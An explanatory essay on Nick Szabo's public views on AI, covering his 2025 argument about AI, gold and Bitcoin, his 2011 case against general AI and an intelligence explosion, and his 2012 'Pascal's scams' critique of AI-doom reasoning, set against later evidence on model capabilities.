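# Nick Szabo on language models, AI doom and AI regulation in the 2020s

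## What Szabo has said in public about AI since 2020

Nick Szabo is an American computer scientist, legal scholar and cryptographer whose ideas helped lead to Bitcoin. He earned a degree in computer science from the University of Washington in 1989 and later a law degree from George Washington University, and much of his work combines the two subjects. In 1994 he developed the idea of the smart contract, an agreement written as software that carries out its own terms. In 1998 he designed bit gold, a digital currency in which participants would use computing power to solve puzzles and a public registry would record who owned each solution. Nobody built it, but Bitcoin resembles it closely enough that people have often taken Szabo for Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, which he denies. He has published many of his essays on money, law and history on his blog, Unenumerated. In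 January 2025 he became chief scientist of JAN3, a company that promotes Bitcoin to governments, with the job of studying what Bitcoin means for monetary policy and international trade (JAN3, 2025).

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude use such models.

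In a 2011 post on Unenumerated, Szabo argued that a sudden takeoff of general machine intelligence was implausible. He has made few known public statements since 2020, and only one of them concerns AI.

### Silence on X and the return in 2025

Szabo used to post often on Twitter, now X. According to Atlas21's *Bitcoin Core v30 incoming* (2025), he returned on 28 September 2025 after nearly five years away, so his absence began in late 2020 or soon after. Most of the public argument about language models took place while he was away.

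| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 or soon after | Szabo stops posting on X |
| June 2021 | He speaks on the history of money at the Bitcoin 2021 conference |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | An open letter asks AI laboratories to pause the training of their largest models for six months |
| May 2023 | Leading researchers and company heads sign a statement that AI poses a risk of human extinction |
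| October 2024 | Szabo speaks on trade and money at the Plan ₿ Forum in Lugano |
| January 2025 | He joins JAN3 |
| 28 September 2025 | He returns to X, in a dispute over Bitcoin's software |
| 10 October 2025 | News sites report his argument about AI, gold and Bitcoin |
| 16 November 2025 | He posts on why cryptocurrencies still depend on trust |
| By 8 May 2026 | JAN3 publishes his essay on the origin of money |

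Atlas21 gives no date for Szabo's last post before the gap. His profile on upcarta, *Nick Szabo*, shows no tweet later than August 2019. That fits the reported gap but does little to confirm it, because upcarta is a site for recommending reading and its users add only what they think is worth reading.

Szabo still spoke in public in those years. The same profile lists the 2021 conference talk, and JAN3 summarises the one he gave in Lugano, where he argued that ancient long-distance trade had relied on gold and silver because no single ruler controlled them, and that Bitcoin could now do the same job. At both events on record he talked about money, even though the public argument about AI was then at its most intense, so his absence from X explains only part of the gap in his public comments on AI.

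Szabo's doubts about general machine intelligence in his 2011 post do not show what he thought of the 2023 letter calling for a pause, because some people who doubted the technology supported the pause. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted this in *Quips are what I've got*, replying to a commenter who thought GPT a hoax with no true intelligence. If that were right, Aaronson wrote, there would be no reason at all to pause the scaling of language models, yet other sceptics of the technology had been urging exactly that. Some sceptics were presumably indifferent to the letter.

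A reader later commented on the 2011 post to ask whether the advances at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had changed Szabo's mind. The archived copy of the page shows no answer. Bloggers often leave comments on old posts unanswered, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence of his views.

When Szabo returned to X, he joined a technical dispute over a planned change to Bitcoin Core, Bitcoin's main software. The change would raise the default limit on the arbitrary data that a user can attach to a transaction from 80 bytes to almost 4 megabytes. Every full node, a computer that keeps and checks the whole transaction record, would have to store that data. Supporters argued that transaction fees would deter abuse. Szabo replied that the fees go to miners, who add new transactions to the record, and "don't provide enough disincentive to protect the full nodes". He added that the change would increase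 legal risk, because someone might store illegal material in the record and it was unclear almost everywhere whether node operators would be liable.

In the exchange that followed, Atlas21 reports, a lawyer, Joe Carlasare, pointed to a court ruling that node operators are not liable for data they neither know of nor control. Szabo conceded that the larger limit might conceivably lower the legal risk, because operators can delete the data in the field at issue, while users can hide data elsewhere in a transaction anyway. But he argued that illegal content that ordinary software can display is more likely to impress judges and jurors than fragments that need special tools to reassemble.

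In a post of 16 November 2025, which Bitcoinist reproduces in part, Szabo discussed the political ideals behind cryptocurrency. He called anarcho-capitalism, the doctrine that markets and private agreements could replace the state, "a wonderfully abstract ideal", and credited it with helping to inspire his own part in inventing cryptocurrency. But he wrote that real cryptocurrencies "are not trustless — they are trust-minimized", and that each has a "legal attack surface", a set of points at which the law can be used against it. He leaves a lot of room here for courts and lawyers, which is a reason for caution in guessing his opinion of AI law from his libertarian reputation. However, this post and the ones from September are about money.

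No known post by Szabo discusses language models, AI doom, a pause in development or AI regulation. Most coverage of his account comes from Bitcoin news sites, which have more reason to report his opinions on Bitcoin than any passing remark about chatbots.

### The October 2025 argument about AI, gold and Bitcoin

U.Today's *AI Will Kill Gold, But Bitcoin Comes out Stronger, Predicts Nick Szabo* (10 October 2025) reports his one public statement on AI in this period. According to the article, Szabo argues that AI will take over production and increase the supply of nearly everything, including the metals people have prized for their rarity, because robots will mine more of them. He expects gold to lose some of its appeal as a store of value once technology determines its quantity, while Bitcoin is protected by its limit of 21 million coins. U.Today adds that Szabo considers Bitcoin's present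 volatility a temporary effect of early adopters and borrowed money, and expects its qualities as a store of value to show over decades.

Szabo's own wording survives at least in part for the September and November posts, but not for this one, which U.Today only paraphrases. This matters because the story changed as it spread. U.Today's article ends by suggesting that AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, might one day pay and request payment in Bitcoin. The article does not attribute this idea to Szabo, and it reads as the reporter's own. That same evening Ergin, in *AI Bolsters Bitcoin While Challenging Gold’s Dominance*, presented the idea as Szabo's suggestion. TokenPost's *How AI Could Make Gold Obsolete and Strengthen Bitcoin’s Role* went further and said he envisioned agents choosing Bitcoin "as their preferred medium of exchange". It also used the phrase "machine money"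 in describing his views, though U.Today had used it only as a subheading.

The claim that Bitcoin is the only asset safe from inflation by outside forces also became stronger as it was repeated. U.Today wrote that Szabo "implies" it, and Ergin dropped the qualification. Both later articles follow the first one's order and much of its phrasing, so the three probably amount to a single source. Only the core claim, that automation makes gold less scarce but doesn't affect Bitcoin's supply, can reasonably be credited to Szabo.

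That contrast is sound as far as it goes. When gold becomes cheaper to extract, or its price rises, miners dig more of it. Bitcoin's software blocks the equivalent response. It pays a reward in new coins to whoever adds the next block of transactions, and the reward, which began at 50 coins, halves every 210,000 blocks. The total therefore cannot pass

210,000 × (50 + 25 + 12.5 + …) = 210,000 × 100 = 21 million.

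If more or faster machines join in, the software makes the puzzle harder every 2,016 blocks so that a new block still arrives about every ten minutes. A thousandfold increase in mining effort would barely change the schedule of new coins. The first half of the argument also has a precedent in seventeenth-century New England, where shell beads served as money until metal tools and larger workshops made them plentiful.

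Labour is only one of the limits on gold output. A tonne of ore often holds no more than a few grams of gold, and blasting, hauling and crushing the rock takes a great deal of energy even if robots do the work. The best deposits also run out first. AI might help find new deposits or make poor ones worth working, but it cannot increase the amount of gold in the ground. Miners add somewhat under 2 per cent a year to the existing stock. At 2 per cent, the stock doubles in about 35 years. If automation doubled that rate, the stock would double in about 18 years. Gold owners would have cause to worry about such a change, but it would be a slow erosion rather than the sudden death in U.Today's headline.

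The argument fits paper money less well than gold. U.Today includes printing money among the things AI will speed up. Central banks can already create as much currency as they like at almost no cost, and policy limits how much they create. More productive machines do not remove that limit. If output rises while the quantity of money stays the same, prices tend to fall.

Bitcoin's price also depends on demand, which a limit on supply doesn't guarantee. Programmers have copied Bitcoin's code many times to launch other currencies with fixed limits, and most of those are worth little. Ergin discusses demand for gold, citing JPMorgan analysts who had observed that economic uncertainty was still driving investors to it as a safe haven. That observation describes buyers in 2025 and doesn't answer a prediction about decades of automated mining, but it does show that people hold gold for reasons other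 than how much is mined each year.

Demand is important in Szabo's theory of money, which he set out again in JAN3's *The Fabric of Desires*. The podcaster Guy Swann (2026), in *Read_943*, introduced the essay as Szabo's first article in nearly a decade, though the upcarta profile lists a blog article from March 2018, about eight years earlier. The essay is about the origin of money and does not mention AI. It describes a fight over a stolen canoe among the Yurok, a people of the Klamath River in northern California, which ended when one side paid the other in strings of dentalium shells. Szabo uses the story to dispute the economist Carl Menger's view that money grew out of barter. He argues that long before there were markets, people needed durable objects of value to settle injuries, marriages and inheritances that came without warning. Shells worked because they were scarce and durable,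 and because in time everybody in the culture wanted them.

By that account, scarcity helps an object become money, but people must also form a shared and lasting desire for it. They have had thousands of years to do so for gold. They may do the same for bitcoin, which began in 2009, and Szabo plainly expects them to, but its limit of 21 million coins does not create that desire.

TokenPost's statement that the ceiling "cannot be altered" is also too strong, and Szabo's other posts that autumn help explain why. The limit holds because the people who run full nodes use software that rejects any block with too many new coins. If enough of them adopted different software, the limit would change. They have strong reasons to refuse, since the change would dilute their own savings, but the limit still depends on people and their incentives. Szabo had just written several posts worrying about the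 costs and legal dangers that node operators face, and in November he insisted that cryptocurrencies reduce the need for trust without eliminating it. He did not link these points to the argument about gold in any of the wording the press reproduced.

The premise of Szabo's October argument is better evidence of what he thinks about AI than its conclusion. He assumes that machines will take over production and raise the supply of most goods, with consequences large enough to unsettle a store of value that has lasted for millennia. Someone who thought the technology was a fad would not reason like that. But the premise does not require general intelligence, because a great many machines that each do one job well, such as robot diggers, could produce the same abundance.

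## General intelligence, specialised machines and language models

Szabo had made the case for specialised machines long before his October 2025 post about gold. On 17 January 2011 he published "The Singularity" on Unenumerated, in response to a movement that several of his friends had joined and that expected self-improving machines to outrun human understanding and control. Szabo agreed that computers had been helping people design better computers since the first compiler, a program that turns human-readable code into machine instructions, and he thought the process might speed up economic growth. But he called the Singularity itself incoherent and "basically a religious idea".

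Szabo's argument has four premises. Specialised machines, each built for one narrow task, will outcompete any general one, because a modern economy runs on the division of labour. Machine learning works only where a computer can simulate the environment accurately. The knowledge that people have written down means almost nothing to a computer. Growth that looks exponential always turns into an S-curve, which flattens as it nears a limit. The first three premises concern whether anyone can build a useful general intelligence, a single system able to learn and do almost any intellectual task. The fourth concerns how far growth can go, so growth could flatten even if he was wrong about general intelligence.

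### The division of labour

Szabo described the history of computing as machines taking over one skill after another. Mechanical calculators took over arithmetic, then vacuum tubes Boolean logic, and the mainframes of the 1950s and 1960s accounting formulae and linear algebra. Each skill had its own period of exponential growth, but he saw no such growth in intelligence as a whole. He expected AI to continue as many specialised programs, each excellent at one task and very poor at others. If somebody did build a general intelligence, "the specialized machines would soundly beat it in the marketplace". In the comments he added that by the time such a machine arrived, specialised software would already be doing nearly all the intellectual work.

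The market has instead moved towards general models, and companies now sell single language models that write software, solve mathematical problems and help with research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures part of this progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Length here means how long the task took skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 they reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Most of the tasks involve software, so the time horizon measures ability in one field better than it measures breadth. The evidence of breadth is that people use the same models for many other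 purposes. A model also fails half the tasks at its time horizon, so someone needs to check its work.

Szabo probably erred in his economic argument by treating machines like workers. People specialise because someone who trains as a surgeon has few years left to train as a tax lawyer. A company that has trained one model can copy it cheaply and use the copies for medical notes and tax returns at the same time, and training on one kind of text often helps with another. Specialised machines also need people to connect them. Szabo observed that programmers spend most of their time on user interfaces and on converting data from one form to another. A model that reads and writes ordinary language does much of that work, an advantage his argument left out.

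Specialised machines are still better at many narrow tasks. A pocket calculator is more reliable at long multiplication than a language model working unaided, and a dedicated chess program is much stronger at chess. Adapting a system to its task can also improve its results, as scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest. This test uses small interactive puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that when the test launched in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent in the standard setup and 100 per cent in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

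The gap of almost 30 points gives Szabo some support, because it came from tailoring. But the tailoring adapted the test to a family of models, and the same general model solved the puzzles in both setups. Szabo had predicted that a machine of that kind would not be competitive at all.

### The cost of a universal learner

In the comments, Szabo tried to argue mathematically for specialisation. He used AIXI, a model of an ideal learner devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In each cycle, AIXI chooses an action, then receives an observation and a reward. To choose, it considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to those that a shorter program can describe, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argues that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent. He also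 says that AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can build it.

Hutter therefore designed a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per cycle. There are roughly 2^*l* such programs, so the cost of running them all is of the order

*t* × 2^*l*.

Each extra bit doubles the work. With *l* = 100, the search covers 2^100 programs, or about 10^30. A computer that tested 10^18 programs a second, which is far beyond any real machine if each program needs many steps, would take about 40,000 years to test them all. A method whose number of steps grew with the square of the length would need only 100 × 100 = 10,000 steps. And 100 bits can store only about a dozen characters of text, which is too short for a program that could hold a conversation or drive a car.

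Szabo said that the limited version takes time exponential in the size of the environment it analyses. In Hutter's result, the time is instead exponential in the maximum length of the candidate programs, which the designer chooses. A large environment can have a short solution. In the game of Nim, where players take turns removing objects from heaps, the number of positions grows enormously as the heaps get bigger, yet a few lines of code are enough to play perfectly. Szabo's practical conclusion still holds, because any program worth finding for a messy real task is much longer than 100 bits. Hutter partly agrees with him. He thinks that intelligence has a simple theory, but he advises anyone building a real system to supply special-purpose algorithms from the start.

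The essayist Gwern Branwen disputed Szabo's use of AIXI. He pointed out that AIXI specialises as it learns, because each observation rules out some environments. He also suggested that the exponent depends on the complexity of the environment (the length of the shortest program that describes it), which might be small. Surviving copies of the thread omit the commenters' names, but it is clear who wrote what because the two men address and quote each other.

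He was right that experience makes AIXI more accurate, and Hutter shows that useful background knowledge, presented early, reduces its errors. But experience doesn't reduce the computation the limited version needs. Hutter's earlier paper *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* applies the bound of 2^*l* × *t* to every cycle, however much the system has already learned. Setup also takes a large amount of computation, which grows exponentially with the length of the mathematical proofs the system has to search.

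Gwern's argument about tools was stronger. He wrote that a general system only has to earn more than it costs to run, not beat every specialised machine. People are slow and understand very little of what goes on inside their computers, but they still use them well, mostly by running a program and seeing whether it seems to work. He saw no reason why a general machine could not do the same. Szabo replied that people are not general learners either, but collections of special-purpose techniques, some inherited and some learned from parents, schools and jobs. He granted that people are much more general than their tools.

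That concession separates two meanings of general intelligence. AIXI is general in the sense that it can learn any computable environment. A person is general in a weaker sense, but a machine only as general as a person would be enough to contradict Szabo's forecast. Language models are general in this weaker sense, and they use tools much as Gwern described. A model working on software writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. It may also be a collection of special-purpose techniques internally, in which case Szabo was right about the structure of intelligence but wrong to think that each technique would be a separate product.

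The cost of AIXItl is, in any case, the cost of one general method, and it sets no minimum for others. Engineers do not find a language model by testing every possible network. They begin with random weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and calculate how a small change to each would reduce the error in the model's predictions. Then they make the changes and repeat. As a rule of thumb, this takes about six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. A network with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens would need

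6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations.

That takes a lot of computation, but it is possible. Testing every setting of the same weights, at 16 bits each, would take 2^1,600,000,000,000 trials. The shortcut is not guaranteed to find the best network. It works because real text has many regularities, whereas AIXI has to handle any computable world.

### Learning without a simulator

Szabo based his second premise on his extensive work with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions, score them, keep the best, and vary those to produce the next generation. To score electronic circuits, for example, the computer simulates how each one would behave. This works well in simple domains, and Szabo noted that a computer could rediscover Kepler's laws from orbital data in seconds. But most of the world is too complicated to simulate. By Szabo's count, John Koza, a pioneer of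 genetic programming (the evolutionary breeding of computer programs), had found about 20 useful inventions in some 20 years, mostly in electronics.

He thought the same obstacle ruled out runaway self-improvement. You have to run a new version of a learning program to score it, and no simulation can replace the run. So he expected gradual progress, fast where simulation was easy and much slower elsewhere.

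Language models avoid the problem in the first stage of their training. The text they learn to predict already contains the right answers, so training can score every token without any simulation. People with experience of the world wrote that text, and the model picks up much of what they knew.

Szabo's premise holds up better in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, this method has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. METR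 asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The unevenness is much as Szabo predicted, but he drew the boundary in slightly the wrong place. Mathematics has no physical environment to simulate, yet it is suitable for training because a program can check a proof, and checking is often possible where simulation is not. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks, so their weakness there may be temporary. Still, METR's own experts found a set of test designs useless, which is a real failure in work that would matter a great deal for automating AI research.

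### Stored knowledge and the Turing test

The third premise has held up worst. Szabo wrote that even if a computer had sensors and all of Wikipedia, almost all of the data would be "nearly meaningless" to it. He compared the computer to Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, if she had also lost most of her sense of touch. People also struggled to make sense of what most software produced.

Developers have since trained language models on Wikipedia and a vast amount of other text. The models answer questions about the material, translate it, summarise it and apply it to problems that do not appear in it, all in ordinary prose. Szabo's argument required the data to be useless to a computer, and these uses contradict that premise even if the words may mean nothing to the model, in the sense that it has no experience of what they refer to.

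In the comments he made a related, testable claim about chatbots. The comment is almost certainly Szabo's, because it opens by thanking a reader for choosing a name, which the blog's owner had just asked anonymous readers to do. He observed that ELIZA, a 1960s program that used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions, had already fooled some people into treating it as human. Computers had since become far more powerful, he argued, but the proportion of people who could see through a chatbot had probably not changed much. He concluded that chatbots' ability to pass as human improves far more slowly than hardware.

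In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen gave ELIZA and modern systems the three-party version of the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The 284 participants were university students and members of an online research panel. Judges who could not tell the difference would pick the machine half the time.

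The judges picked ELIZA as the human 23 per cent of the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a rather introverted young person who knew internet slang, considerably more often than they picked the actual human. Szabo's claim of near stagnation was reasonable in 2011, but it no longer holds after GPT-4.5.

Other results from the same study are more favourable to Szabo's view. Without the character instructions, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 per cent, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024, scored only 21 per cent, slightly less than a program almost 60 years older. The five-minute tests were also short. Another commenter had pointed Szabo to the terms of a $20,000 bet between the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, which require two-hour interviews.

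Szabo also objected that talking passably like a human is nowhere near the same as thinking like one, which would hold whatever the pass rate. The character instructions support his point, since they doubled GPT-4.5's success without improving its reasoning, so the test must measure style to a large extent. The commenter fairly asked what *would* persuade him that a machine could think like a human, but most practical purposes don't require an answer. A machine can do a programmer's job without thinking as a programmer does, and Szabo, who described computers as useful but "very alien" intelligences, would presumably agree.

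### S-curves and the intelligence explosion

Szabo based the last premise on physics. The amount of information a civilisation can process depends on how many particles it can reach. Nothing travels faster than light, so after a time *T* the civilisation can have reached only particles within a sphere whose radius is proportional to *T* and whose volume is proportional to *T*³. Exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth, so exponential growth in computing must end unless physicists discover something new.

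Gwern accepted the logic but thought the limit "so ridiculously high that it might as well be infinite". He cited the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. A current AI chip performs roughly 10^16. The gap is about 115 doublings, or 230 years of growth at one doubling every two years. Even if Lloyd's limit were too high by a factor of a trillion, about 75 doublings would remain. Physical limits therefore prove that growth will stop, but give almost no indication of whether it will stop soon.

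Szabo answered that practical limits arrive long before physical ones. Processor speeds had already levelled off, and transport had barely got faster since the 1970s. Tim May, a former Intel engineer, agreed in the comments, noting that a leading chip factory cost under $20 million around 1970 and more than $5 billion by 2011. He doubted that customers would pay for factories at $20 billion. Companies now build factories on that scale, and the demand for AI helps to pay for them. Processor speeds did stay flat, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip and total computing power kept rising, as often happens when a new technology takes over from one that has reached its limits.

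The level at which machines' abilities plateau also matters. A commenter called Emile argued that machines able to do whatever an average person can do through a computer would transform the economy, even if nobody called them generally intelligent and their abilities levelled off soon afterwards.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more careful case against runaway growth in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Unlike Szabo, he is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He objects to the growth rates needed for an intelligence explosion, whose believers expect machines to quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Even with a doubling every two years, it takes 20 years. Many believers therefore assume hyperbolic growth,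 in which each doubling takes less time than the last and intelligence becomes infinite at a definite date. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad cites a 1960 hyperbolic model as a well-known warning: it predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. From 1971 to 2014, the computing industry kept doubling chip capacity at the regular pace known as Moore's law, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold. Companies made up the difference by spending far more and hiring far more people.

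That example can also support the opposite conclusion. Growth continued because research effort rose as fast as productivity fell, and if AI systems can do research, each improvement in AI adds to the effort. Suppose that each doubling of capability multiplies research effort by *a* and divides research productivity by *b*. If *a* is smaller than *b*, each doubling takes longer than the last and growth slows down, as Thorstad expects. If *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.5, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling that takes a year, the total is

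1 + 3/4 + 9/16 + … = 4 years

for an infinite number of doublings. Physical limits would break the pattern long before then, as Szabo said, but they might do so a very long way above the human level.

Nobody has measured *a* and *b* well. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

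This is a problem for Thorstad, who expects returns to diminish. It is less of a problem for Szabo, who always allowed that computers would help to improve computers and that growth might be very fast for a time. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to judge, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. About a year of faster progress at one company could be either the early part of an S-curve or the start of an intelligence explosion.

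## Improbable catastrophes and the burden of proof

In a comment under Szabo's 2011 post, Zach K argued that an unfriendly Singularity could be so bad that even people who gave it a really low probability should be concerned. Zach K was defending the Singularity Institute, a charity that wanted to work out how to make a generally intelligent machine friendly before anybody built one.

Szabo's 2011 reply and his July 2012 blog essay "Pascal's scams" contain most of his known case against AI doom, the view that advanced AI is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity. Both are about a decade older than ChatGPT, and he has no known posts on the subject since 2020.

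### The reply to Zach K

Szabo told Zach K to be highly suspicious of arguments that combine a very low probability with very severe harm. People know so little about general intelligence, he wrote, that a probability some people guess at 1 per cent could almost as easily be 0.001 per cent or a millionth of 1 per cent. They can also invent endless disasters that the laws of physics allow, but the average probability of these is practically zero, and guarding against them all would take an infinite amount of money. He also considered claims about general AI too vague to falsify. He concluded that sceptics have no duty to refute each new scenario, and that "the burden of proof is on the people asking for money".

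The point about endless disasters proves less than it seems to. If infinitely many scenarios are mutually exclusive, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the average must be zero. But a particular scenario can still be likely. People can imagine endless ways to die, yet heart disease is a common cause of death. Szabo later remarked that the robot apocalypse alone could play out in a near-infinity of ways. This makes each detailed story improbable, but the probabilities of the separate stories add up, and Zach K was worried about the total.

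The point about uncertain guesses is easier to judge with numbers. The expected loss from a disaster is its probability multiplied by the number of lives it would cost. If the disaster killed all 8 billion people, Szabo's three probabilities would give these results:

| Probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 80 million lives |
| 0.001 per cent | 80,000 lives |
| A millionth of 1 per cent | 80 lives |

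The highest figure is a million times the lowest, which seems to make the calculation useless. But a person who has no idea which probability is right, and so gives the three equal weight, gets

(80,000,000 + 80,000 + 80) / 3 ≈ 27 million lives.

Almost all of that comes from the 1 per cent figure. Even with only a one in a thousand chance of being right, that figure would add 80,000 lives to the expected loss. Uncertainty alone therefore does not reduce the expected loss, so Szabo needs a reason to favour the low figures.

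In July 2012, Szabo joined a thread about his essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worried about AI. He wrote in *[LINK] Nick Szabo* (2012) that he thought extreme consequences from general AI were highly unlikely, mainly because specialised algorithms are generally far superior to general ones. When another commenter asked how sure he was, he answered that he was far more confident in his own view than in his opponents', but nowhere close to highly confident.

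That modest answer has a large effect on the calculation. Suppose he was 90 per cent sure that specialised machines ruled out the danger, and that the risk was 1 per cent if he was wrong. The overall risk would be 0.1 × 1 per cent, or 0.1 per cent, and the expected loss 8 million lives. For the expected loss to be no more than 80 lives, his chance of being wrong would have to be at most one in a million, and few forecasts about technology deserve that much confidence.

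Szabo might reject this exercise, since he told Zach K that putting numbers on such uncertain probabilities is "worse than useless" and that people should examine the assumptions instead. This is good advice for a debate, but people still have to decide how to spend their money. Anyone who spends nothing on a danger has judged it less important than the alternatives, whether or not they estimated its probability.

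### "Pascal's scams"

In the seventeenth century the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the possible reward was infinite. Szabo's essay of 14 July 2012 is about finite versions of this wager, which he considered more harmful. In these arguments, a tiny probability of an enormous loss is enough to justify great expense or effort. The same reasoning applies to gains, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion seems worth almost $1 million of effort. Szabo objected that a lottery has known odds, whereas most low probability estimates in real life are low because the evidence is poor.

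He saw three problems with such estimates. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-billion chance. The consequences are as uncertain as the probability, so an attempt to avoid disaster might cause it. And believers can't propose an affordable experiment that would greatly lower their estimate before the time comes to act. In a sequel nine days later he listed other examples, including fears of a financial crash worse than the one in 2008, the terrorism scares after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and hopes for self-replicating nanotechnology.

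His account of poor evidence has a mathematical flaw. He wrote that new evidence is as likely to raise such a probability by some factor as to lower it by the same factor. Take an estimate of 1 in 1,000 and a factor of ten. The new estimate would be either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, with equal chances, and the average of the two is

(0.01 + 0.0001) / 2 = 0.00505,

or about 1 in 200. A consistent person's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they expect to hold after seeing the evidence. So anyone who agreed with Szabo about the evidence should already believe 1 in 200, five times the figure they started with. For 1 in 1,000 to be right, the tenfold fall has to be ten times as likely as the tenfold rise. Szabo did add that a fall was more likely, because human imagination and bias inflate such fears. He may well be right, but then his case depends on the size of the bias, and he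 did not estimate it.

He was also less hostile to small probabilities than the essay suggests. A commenter in the LessWrong thread gave asteroids as an example. A search costing roughly $100 million had located more than 90 per cent of asteroids the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, and one that large hits the Earth about once every hundred million years. The chance of an impact in any given century is about one in a million, a tenth of the middle figure in Szabo's reply to Zach K. Yet Szabo agreed that the asteroid threat was probably not a Pascal's scam. Astronomers can compute orbits from data, engineers can simulate a defence and test it if necessary, and further observation improves the odds. He approved of spending most of the money on finding asteroids before speculating about how to stop them.

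Air travel is a similar case. Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022), puts the chance of a fatal crash from engine failure at no more than one in a million flights. Pilots still practise for emergencies that most of them will never meet, and people admire them for it. But airlines have records of millions of flights a year, and no comparable record exists for superintelligence, so the example supports Szabo's emphasis on evidence as much as it supports acting on small risks.

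He applied the test too strictly to disease. In the same reply he wrote that future diseases might well be a threat, but that people had no general way to describe it in advance, and he grouped all but well-understood diseases with the other speculative dangers. Less than eight years later, Covid-19 began to kill millions of people. Nobody could have described that virus in 2012, but stocks of masks and general vaccine research were still worth paying for. Unlike AI doom, pandemics have a long history from which to estimate their frequency, but it can be sensible to prepare for a threat before anybody can say exactly what form it will take.

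Szabo's warning that precautions can backfire has held up better. If a project has a 60 per cent chance of reducing a risk by some amount and a 40 per cent chance of increasing it by the same amount, its expected benefit is only a fifth of what its supporters promise. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave safety as a reason for starting their companies, which now compete to build the most powerful models. Even people who share the founders' original worry disagree about whether the companies have made the world safer on balance.

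### When the danger is not improbable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had answered the comparison with Pascal before Szabo made it. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, written no later than early 2010, he argued that a large payoff does not make an argument bad, and that Pascal's wager fails because the probability is tiny and because other, equally improbable gods might punish the same belief. He complained that people hear of a large payoff and assume without checking that the probability must be small.

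A LessWrong commenter made the same defence in 2012, writing that the Singularity Institute considered the risks "quite probable" and had rejected Pascal-type reasons for donating. This defends the institute fairly, but not Zach K, whose argument explicitly covered people who thought the probability was really low.

Others in the LessWrong thread were not satisfied. One pointed out that the appeal becomes Pascalian again for any reader who examines the institute's case, finds it weak and assigns a low probability. Another observed that a donation helps only if the charity succeeds where everybody else would have failed, and the chance of that might be tiny even if the danger is large. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent and a project lowers it to 9.999 per cent, the expected benefit is 80,000 lives, but there is only a 1 in 100,000 chance that the project prevents extinction.

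In a later comment, *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, apparently by Yudkowsky, the writer disowned in advance any case for the institute, by then renamed MIRI, that put the chance of friendly AI saving the world no higher than 1 in 2,000. He would not take on a long-term project at such odds and thought people should find or start one with better odds. A 1 in 2,000 chance of saving 8 billion people is worth 4 million lives in expectation, so he too was unwilling to decide by expected value alone. He and Szabo disagreed mainly about how likely the danger was.

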